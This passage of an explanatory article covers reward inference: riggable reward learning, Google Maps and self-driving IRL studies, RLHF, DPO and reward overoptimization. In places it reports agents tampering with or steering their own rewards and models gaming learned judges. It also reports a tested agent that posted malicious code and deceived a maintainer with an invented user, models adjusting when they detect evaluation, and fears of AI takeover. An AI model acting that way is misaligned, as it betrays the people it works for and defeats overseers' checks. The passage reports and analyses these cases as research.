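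In 2015 Soares and colleagues set out five conditions an agent should meet so that people can correct it, such as shutting down on request and not interfering with the off switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five across a class of environments in which it can also tamper with its own reward. If this is right, a better posterior over rewards would not be enough, and designers would have to build in some of the safety separately.

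### Steering the evidence

A robot that learns while it acts can influence what it learns. Dewey's value learner did this when it chose to ask the owner's child about mud. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would prevent this.

A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's observations can reveal but its actions cannot alter:

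P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here h is everything the agent has done and seen, μ is a possible environment, and the sum is over all possible environments. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent should win a chess game as white or as black, and the agent can secretly swap the two goals before the toss. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because then it has to make its own side lose, which is much easier than winning.

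Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. One possible reward gives 10 for becoming a banker, and the other gives 1 for becoming a doctor. The first parent's answer settles which reward counts. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced both rewards by 1, since 9 is still more than 1.

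In a small grid version, Armstrong and colleagues treated the mother's answer as correct and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each step. They compared the standard agent with one whose reward is set by what the mother would have said if asked, whether or not it asks her.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Other agent's true reward |
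|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother for an answer it already knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent knows what both parents would say. It avoids asking because the rules give each career a probability of one half until somebody answers.

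The other agent is an example of a general fix. If an agent is told to maximize the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it is instead told to maximize the reward that somebody *would have written* if nobody had switched it on. Armstrong and colleagues show that a change of this kind can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

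Assistance games have a similar protection, because θ is fixed before the assistant does anything. If the assistant's model of the person is right, it cannot expect any question to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. Other kinds of manipulation may remain, since Garber and colleagues cite a 2024 result that an assistant can have reasons to interfere with what a person observes when neither of them sees everything.

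The repair also requires designers to settle much in advance. To define the answer that a parent would have given, they have to define "parent" and "asking" in terms the system can use. They also have to give up some control, because Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it is running to be riggable. If the designers find a mistake in the rules after switching the agent on, the protection that stops the agent from changing what it learns may also stop them from correcting the mistake.

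## How have inferred rewards done in route planning and self-driving cars?

Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to explain the routes taxi drivers choose. They recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, on a map with over 300,000 road segments. Their reward had 22 features, such as miles of motorway and the number of left turns. They trained it on a fifth of the trips they kept and used it to predict the routes of the others from their start and end points. On 53% of those trips, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance the driver covered. The figure was 43% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

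The score wasn't higher partly because people disagree about routes. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008) cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 recorded routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. No route got more than eight votes, and 15 of the students changed their choice depending on the time of day or the weather. A single reward that ignores who is driving and when cannot predict all of these choices.

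### Google Maps

Google later applied the same idea to roads worldwide. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a network of 200 million states, each a road segment, and 110 million training trips. The trips came from people who used the app's navigation mode during a two-week period. The researchers discarded trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and used about 100 road segments. The features of each segment included its predicted travel time, length, speed limit, surface and road type.

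Navigation suits reward inference because the destination changes from request to request, while the reward for using a road can stay the same. A policy would have to specify which way to turn on every road for every possible destination. If Google stored that policy as a table, it would have 200 million times as many entries as a table for one destination. With an inferred reward, Google can calculate the reward for every road once, store the results and use an ordinary search algorithm to find the best route for each request. This is the transfer advantage that Abbeel and Ng had hoped for, at least for new destinations.

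Inferring a reward on this scale is expensive. The researchers' algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), saves time by modelling drivers' choices in detail only near the route they took:

1. Take a recorded trip and the current reward. Find the best route to the trip's destination from every road segment.
2. Calculate the turns of an imagined driver who weighs up all possible paths for the next H segments, usually but not always choosing well, and then follows the best route for the rest of the trip.
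3. From each point on the recorded trip, predict which segments this imagined driver would use. Then predict which segments they would use if they first took the turn that the real driver took.
4. Adjust the reward to favour the segments that appear more often in the second prediction than in the first.
5. Repeat with other trips.

The method becomes the maximum entropy model when H has no limit, Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action model when H = 1, and a model in which drivers never make mistakes when H = 0. Setting H to 10 produced the best routes, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum entropy model. The researchers suspect that people plan in a similar way, considering the next part of a trip in detail and the rest only roughly.

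A limited horizon also keeps the maximum entropy model's sum finite. This sum adds up the weights of all paths to the destination, including paths that go round in circles. Suppose every junction has three exits and every segment has a reward of −c. There are about 3ⁿ paths of n segments, each with a weight of exp(−cn), so without a limited horizon the sum is finite only if c is above about 1.1. If training brings the rewards too close to zero, longer and longer paths dominate the sum and it grows without limit.

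The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They also merged road segments where drivers had no choice of exit and stored junctions more compactly. Together, these two changes made training 2.7 times as fast. Training the final worldwide reward still took 1.4 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor would do in 1.4 years.

### Where the improvement came from

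The researchers compared the inferred reward with predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Worldwide, the share of car trips with an exact match rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%.

For scooters and other two-wheelers, the reported improvement was 24.1%. The paper had no worldwide data for these vehicles, and its results for them come from nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. Barnes (2023) still calls both improvements global in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, a post on Google's research blog.

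The researchers also used these nine areas to compare several kinds of reward. The table shows the share of exact matches, using RHIP for inference. The parameter counts are for worldwide versions.

| Reward | Parameters | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time alone | | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Inferred: weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
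| Inferred: neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Inferred: a correction for each road link | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Inferred: neural network and corrections | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The hand-tuned penalties helped with cars but slightly reduced exact matches for two-wheelers. Inferring better weights for a simple sum of features added 2.8 percentage points for cars, a little over a third of the total improvement, and 4.7 points for two-wheelers, about 43% of the total. Most of the rest required a separate correction for each link in the road network. Training penalized large corrections, which works like a prior that most links need no correction.

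Barnes gives an example of such a correction from Nottingham. Google's data marked a road as private because it had a large gate, so the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and people regularly drove through it. The algorithm learned a large positive correction for that stretch, which offset the penalty for private roads. In Spokane, it learned a large negative correction for a road that the map wrongly marked as drivable. Training kept the rewards at or below zero, so no route could gain reward by going in circles, as the boat did in CoastRunners.

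These corrections reflect errors in the map more than what drivers want. In Nottingham, the reward reflects the fact that one gate is left open, and it will be wrong if somebody starts closing that gate. Another of the paper's examples, in Syracuse, involves a similar road that is occasionally closed. The corrections also can't help with a newly built road, because no recorded trips have used it, but the general part of the reward, which depends on features such as speed limit and surface, can still apply there.

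Assuming that drivers make mistakes also helped. When the reward was a weighted sum of features, a method that assumed drivers always take the best route matched 42.4% of car trips, slightly fewer than the hand-tuned costs did. The three models that allow for mistakes all matched more than 45%. The choice among those three made little difference. With the largest reward function, RHIP beat the next best method by about 0.2 percentage points for both cars and two-wheelers, which could be due to chance.

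### What a matching route shows

Training for every inferred reward in the table started from the engineers' hand-tuned costs. The researchers received those costs as finished numbers, without seeing all the features behind them, so an inferred reward could keep some knowledge from the engineers that it couldn't have learned from the data. Much of the engineers' judgement probably remains in the costs of roads that few people use. The results show that recorded trips can improve a good handwritten reward, but not that they could have replaced it.

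The recorded drivers were also using the app's directions. Some of them took a road because the app told them to, and the algorithm counts this as a preference for that road. If the old reward had shaped those directions, this probably improved its results in the comparison, so the real improvement could be larger than the reported one. But it also means that the new reward was partly fitted to routes the old one had recommended. If Google later trains on trips guided by the new reward, some of the match between its routes and the drivers' routes will come from drivers following the app's directions.

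Even a perfect match with a driver's route would not prove that the route was good, since drivers can miss better routes or stick to familiar ones. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* acknowledges that its reward will include some things that do not reflect what users want, despite extensive work to remove poor routes from the data. A better test would be whether people who get the new routes arrive sooner or are more satisfied. Barnes reports "intuitive wins" in experiments that compared the two versions on real users, but gives no figures.

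Predicting what drivers will do is enough for some purposes, such as forecasting traffic. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, inferred a reward from taxi trips in Shanghai. It predicted routes better than the models transport planners usually use, even to destinations not in the training data. Their reward for a road can depend on where the driver is going, so it can account for drivers whose priorities change near the end of a trip. Google's method of storing one reward per road would not work here, because the values would change with every destination.

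### Scoring a car's next few seconds

Unlike a navigation app, which leaves the driving to a person, a self-driving car also has to decide many times a minute how hard to brake or accelerate, and a bad decision can injure someone. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a system that the self-driving car company Motional tested in Las Vegas.

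DriveIRL uses handwritten rules to generate between 50 and 150 possible movements for the next few seconds, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A neural network then scores each movement, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The network learned its scores from a dataset of about 556 hours of expert driving, using the Boltzmann formula with the generated movements as the options. So the inferred reward only ranks movements that the handwritten rules generate.

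The expert's movement is usually not among the options, so training treats the closest option as the expert's choice. The researchers first remove options that might be unsafe. When they skipped this step, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.036. They also chose the network's features by hand, including the time until a possible collision, the distance to the car ahead and the sharpest change in acceleration. When they left out the time until a collision, the collision rate was 0.055.

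An optional safety filter removes dangerous movements before the network scores them. It simulates the car following each movement for one second and then braking firmly, while the other vehicles brake hard. It rejects the movement if the car would come within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead.

In a first test on the Las Vegas Strip, the system drove 8.8 miles without the filter, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove 6.9 miles with no such takeovers. In both tests, the driver also took over where the rules required it. These distances are too short to show much about the system's safety.

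### Searching with a written reward

DriveIRL's generator produces the same kinds of movement in every situation, and most of them are unsuitable. Sometimes all of them are, so even a perfect scoring method couldn't select a good one. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the generator with a tree search similar to AlphaGo's. The search plans only the car's speed along its lane, looking eight seconds ahead in half-second steps, with five possible changes in acceleration at each step. That makes about 150 billion possible sequences, and the search uses 400 rounds of exploration to find promising ones.

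The search needs a reward to tell it which sequences are promising, and Motional's engineers wrote this one by hand. It includes penalties for strong acceleration, sudden changes in acceleration, deviating from the speed limit, getting too close to the car ahead and colliding. Before a scaling factor that applies to everything, the penalties for a single half-second step include:

| What happens | Calculation | Penalty |
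|---|---|---|
| Driving 5 m/s below the speed limit | 0.1 × 5 | 0.5 |
| Braking steadily at 3 m/s² | 0.2 × 3² | 1.8 |
| Stopping 1 m behind the car ahead instead of 2 m | 10 × 1² | 10 |
| Hitting the car ahead at a relative speed of 5 m/s | 10 × 5² | 250 |

With these weights, the search will brake hard to avoid a crash. It passes 100 candidate movements to a neural network, which picks the one that most resembles expert driving. This network learned from 1,360 hours of human driving, in much the same way as DriveIRL's. Roughly, the inferred reward determines how gradually the car slows down when the written reward requires it to.

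Tomov and colleagues tested four systems on public roads in Las Vegas. A safety driver took over whenever the car's behaviour seemed unsafe.

| System | Reward | Miles driven | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | Inferred | 64.3 | 45 | 1.43 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | Inferred, after handwritten safety checks | 87.9 | 13 | 6.76 |
| Tree search alone | Written | 115.8 | 15 | 7.68 |
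| TreeIRL | Written for the search, inferred for the final choice | 268.4 | 15 | 17.89 |

On the road, DriveIRL had 12.5 times as many safety takeovers per mile as TreeIRL, and about eight times as many for traffic lights. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as about two orders of magnitude safer, but the factor exceeds 100 only for failures to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, where DriveIRL had 25 in 64 miles and TreeIRL had none in 268. Even this factor is uncertain, because a system that fails once every 90 miles, which is about 35 times better than DriveIRL, would still have about a 5% chance of driving 268 miles without a failure.

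### Did the written reward do better?

The car went more than five times as far between takeovers with the written reward alone as with DriveIRL's inferred reward. But the two systems differ in much more than the reward. The search considers how other vehicles will probably move and generates candidates to suit the situation, while DriveIRL generates its candidates from a fixed recipe. The systems also used different software to turn the chosen movement into steering and braking, each picked because it worked better with that system.

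Takeovers are a partly subjective measure of safety too. When the researchers replayed them in simulation, many would not have ended in a collision. The gap between the systems was much smaller in 717 detailed simulations of difficult situations. The car hit something in front of it in 5% of simulations with DriveIRL, 4% with the search alone, and 3% with either TreeIRL or the filtered version of DriveIRL.

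Comparing DriveIRL with and without the filter is fairer, because both versions have the same inferred reward and control software. Adding the filter reduced takeovers per mile by nearly 80%. But the people in the car noted slow driving every 2.8 miles instead of every 5.9, and discomfort every 1.05 miles instead of every 1.74. The filter prevented some bad decisions, but sometimes left only a choice between braking too hard and driving too slowly.

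Comparing TreeIRL with the search alone shows what an inferred reward can add to a written one, because both use the same search and control software. Takeovers per mile fell by more than half when TreeIRL used the inferred reward to make the final choice. If the two systems were equally safe, a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty, assuming takeovers were independent and the roads equally difficult.

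The ride also seemed smoother to the people in the car, who noted jerky driving every 13.4 miles instead of every 2.8. According to the car's logs, the frequency of mild uncomfortable braking fell by more than half, but harsh braking and sudden taps on the brake hardly changed.

These results give some support to using both kinds of reward, although a takeover every 18 miles is still far from driving without supervision. They don't show how well a search guided by an inferred reward alone would do, since none of the four systems used one.

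### Copying, rules and self-play

Other approaches to driving also have difficulties. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) compared a system that copies human driving with a simple rule for following a lane and keeping a safe distance. When the simulator kept the car on the human's recorded path and only checked what each system would have done next, the copying system scored 0.90 out of 1 and the rule 0.30. When each system controlled the car and its actions affected what happened next, the rule scored 0.76 and the copying system 0.67.

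The copying system did worse because small errors took the car into situations not in its training data. The rule may have had an unfair advantage because the other simulated cars followed a similar rule. But it also scored higher, 0.73 to 0.68, when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. In a public competition on the same benchmark, the entry that scored highest when controlling the car was mostly rule-based, with a learned model correcting only the later part of each plan.

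Reinforcement learning lets a car practise recovering from its mistakes. The Gigaflow system trains by *self-play*, in which the same policy controls every car, so the traffic becomes more realistic as the policy improves. According to Tomov and colleagues, Gigaflow beat the best earlier results on several driving benchmarks. Motional built its own version because the original code was unavailable. In simulation, that version scored 0.38 for comfort, compared with 0.98 for TreeIRL, and left the drivable area more often. The reimplementation or Motional's choice of reward could explain the poor results, so they are weak evidence against self-play.

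### What people wrote and what the data supplied

Google and Motional combined written and inferred rewards in different ways. In Google Maps, engineers wrote the initial costs and the data then changed them, sometimes for a single road. In Motional's TreeIRL, a fixed written reward selects which movements to consider, and the inferred reward chooses among them.

The kind of data each company had may explain part of this difference. Google had millions of trips that directly showed which roads people use, and its errors mostly lead to a worse route. Recordings of careful drivers contain a lot about comfortable braking but very little about emergencies, where mistakes matter most. Motional could cover emergencies with rules about distance and collisions, which are easier to write than rules for a comfortable driving style.

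Tomov and colleagues suggest that an inferred reward could eventually replace the hand-written one inside the search, which might make the separate scoring network unnecessary. Such a system would have to learn how much risk to accept using data from drivers who rarely come close to a crash.

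## How much do language models rely on inferred rewards?

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses such judgements to train language models. It is reward inference from comparisons, in three stages:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer.
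2. Developers fit a reward model r, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where a is the preferred answer, b is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

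In the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r(a) − r(b)) is the probability that a person prefers a to b, so the second stage fits the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 higher than the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred answer 1 lower.

### From backflips to instructions

The method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent and asked which was better. The agent trained on the current estimate of the reward while people judged clips of its latest behaviour.

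After 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the real score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

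The model of human choices assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, someone would pick a clip whose reward is 10 lower than the other's only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so one lapse of attention could distort the whole learned reward. The 10% allowance keeps the probability of such a choice from falling below 5%.

The timing of people's judgements also mattered. If all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and so played endless rallies.

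*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to general instructions with InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune its GPT-3 model. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave up to 36 comparisons per prompt.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred those of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, though GPT-3 has 175 billion. Some of this improvement came from training on sample answers, so comparing InstructGPT with a model trained only on those answers is a better test of the inferred reward. People preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time.

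The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted contractors' choices about as well, with 72.4% accuracy for the contractors they had learned from and 69.6% for others. But these were the preferences of a small group, and Ouyang and colleagues avoid calling them human values in general.

### Where is the prior?

The second stage returns a single reward. Its formula has no prior term, which is equivalent to using a uniform prior, as in maximum entropy methods. In practice, other choices make some rewards more likely than others. For example, Christiano and colleagues penalized large parameters, which is equivalent to using a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

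The pretrained network probably matters more. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and fine-tuning changes it only to a limited extent. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues show how much can depend on this starting point. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on new comparisons of the kind used in training. At the largest size, their average accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

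When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often. In Bayesian terms, many rewards were consistent with the comparisons, and pretraining acted as an implicit prior that helped decide among them. MandRIL's learned starting point played a similar role, but Xu and colleagues had trained it to predict what demonstrators wanted, whereas the implicit prior from pretraining depends partly on a random seed.

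The penalty for drifting acts as a different kind of prior, over answers instead of rewards. Let π_ref(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, and π(y) the new model's. The third stage maximizes

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and has nothing to do with how reliably people choose. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence of the new model from the original. Now define

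π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first part doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

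Suppose someone asks how to get mud out of a rug, and the reward model scores confident, detailed answers too highly. The table shows how often the trained model gives each of three answers.

| Answer | Score | Original model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Longer and correct | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Recommends a product that doesn't exist | 3 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1 |

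A strong penalty limits the damage because the original model rarely invents products, but it doesn't correct the score of 3. Korbak and colleagues add that without the penalty, even a perfect reward would make the model give only its highest-scoring answers, so it would lose all variety.

### Direct preference optimization

The formula for π* also works backwards. Given the original model and the trained one, it reveals the reward for which the trained model is optimal:

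r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to skip the separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. The loss for a comparison becomes

−log σ( β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/π_ref(b)) )

Developers can minimize this directly by adjusting the language model, without reinforcement learning. In the example with β = 1, training raised the probability of the invented product from 0.01 to 0.149 and lowered that of the short answer from 0.90 to 0.669. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 2.70 and −0.30. They differ by 3, as do the two scores.

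*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) still infers a reward, but stores it in the language model's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward that the Bradley–Terry model can, up to a constant for each prompt. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF and did at least as well at summaries and single-turn dialogue.

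### Optimizing a reward model too hard

A reward model learns from answers that earlier versions of the language model wrote. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards answers with higher scores, including any that the reward model overrates.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of optimizing against a learned reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized against those with either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

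In both cases the true reward rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gain in true reward:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking from about 148 answers, and falls back to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

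Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The drift penalty did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the original model. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

DPO also suffers from over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also describes DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not stop the over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

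More comparisons help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

s √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM fit the prompt, and in this model the data contain no information about the rest. So the policy can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve is at most about s√(2 log N) above the average.

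If pM grows from a thousand to a million and K is not the limit, the maximum gain rises by only 38%. The formula also suggests that K, the amount the model is allowed to drift, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a larger K risks over-optimization and a smaller one wastes data.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. The best true reward that each learned reward model could achieve followed √log M closely, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, so they did not test what happens when training changes the model itself.

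### Do ensembles and Bayesian reward models help?

Training can exploit a single reward model's errors. A natural remedy is to train several models and trust their rewards less when they disagree, as a rough substitute for a posterior over reward functions. Christiano and colleagues already averaged several reward models in 2017.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested groups of five reward models. The groups did better than single reward models, and they did better still when their members had been pretrained separately. But every group still had errors that all its members shared, and training taught the language model to exploit them. Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, training for quality made them too long, and training for helpfulness led to formulaic answers.

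*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that the loss from using a group of n reward models in place of the true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, if the models' errors are independent and average out to zero. A group of 100 therefore has about a tenth of the loss of a single model. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, however, adding models reduces the random error but leaves that bias in place.

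As with the parcel robot, uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make a language model cautious, and the drift penalty doesn't change this. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading can even favour uncertain answers. It averages exp(r/β) instead of r, and for a bell-shaped posterior this gives an answer a score of

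mean + variance/(2β)

To make the rule cautious, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can lower the reward but is penalized for moving it away from the posterior. The variance term is then subtracted instead of added. Suppose β = 0.5, one answer has a certain reward of 1, and another has a mean reward of 1.2 with a variance of 0.5. The second answer scores 1.2 on average, 1.7 under the Bayesian reading and 0.7 with the adversary, so only the cautious rule ranks the first answer higher. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and they stress that the rule is only as good as the estimate of the variance.

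In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) built a reward model with an explicit prior. The model scores an answer by adding up many non-negative factors, and the prior favours rewards in which most factors are close to zero. This is meant to leave less room for accidental patterns, such as a link between length and quality.

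With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter model, a reward model with the prior reached 74.2% accuracy on new comparisons, compared with 68.8% for a standard reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the prior reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.488 to 0.123. The prior helped most when data were scarce, as expected from Bayes' rule. On one benchmark, 1,000 comparisons with the prior gave about the same accuracy as 20,000 without it.

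The method improved a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters much less, from 93.1% to 93.6%. Duan and colleagues also trained a language model on their reward, and two experts compared its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The experts preferred the new answers 51% of the time and the old ones 31%. This shows the reward was useful, but not what the prior contributed, because a standard reward model might also have improved on the original.

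### The return of written rewards

For some tasks, developers can avoid using a reward model. A program can compare the answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution, or run tests on code. Since 2025, training on such *verifiable rewards* has become a standard way to improve reasoning and programming. It needs no human comparisons, and training can continue for much longer than with a reward model because a correct answer is still correct however much the model has changed.

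The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had the highest exploit rate in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, using written rules that rewarded it for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in a required format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because it had found that they could lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. In a later stage of training its main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company used written rules for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

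Verifiable rewards remove the errors of a learned reward model, but they bring back mistakes by the people who write the tests, such as the loophole in KernelBench's timer.

Many requests to language models have no answer that a program can check. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent and found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Classification and question answering, which are easier to score automatically, made up about 18%. Those figures are from 2022, before coding agents were widely used, but a program still can't check whether a condolence letter is tactful.

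*Rubrics* extend written rewards to some of these requests. A rubric for the question about the rug might give 3 points for advising the owner to let the mud dry first, 2 for suggesting a test on a hidden corner, and −5 for recommending a product that doesn't exist. Somebody writes these criteria and their weights, as in a traditional reward function, but a second, trained language model decides which ones the answer meets. The reward is the sum of the points for those criteria.

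That model can be wrong in ways that training exploits. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), language models judged solutions to school-level mathematics problems, and their judgements served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, even when several models did the judging. The model in training apparently learned to produce kinds of answers that all the judges wrongly rated highly.

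Language models rely least on inferred rewards when a program can check the result, and most when quality is a matter of judgement. A rubric reduces that reliance but does not remove it.

### High scores and actual help

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave lectures in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Christiano had led the 2017 work on human preferences and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and that one person could no more stop them than stop the US military.

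*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Hinton regard RLHF as a temporary fix, because training rewards a model for getting a high score and not for helping people. More capable models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It posted malicious code online to complete its task, then tried to deceive the person who maintained the software, partly by inventing a user who vouched for the change. The example shows that a model pursued its task at other people's expense, but it doesn't show which part of the model's training was responsible.

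A model can also score well on a hand-written reward without being helpful, for example by passing a test without doing the work. Training on scores can still help. People preferred InstructGPT's answers, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the true reward rose before it fell. The concern is stronger optimization, and models that can influence how people grade them.

In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. If so, human comparisons may show only how a model behaves when it expects to be checked. A reward inferred from them could leave its other behaviour undetermined, just as the trips past the locked nursery didn't reveal the owner's wishes about the baby.

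In an interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. But he did not think any single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control. He hoped AI systems would work out a solution themselves, which would require people to judge whether the solution was good or had merely earned a high score.

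## How is reward inference used in robotics, economics and medicine?

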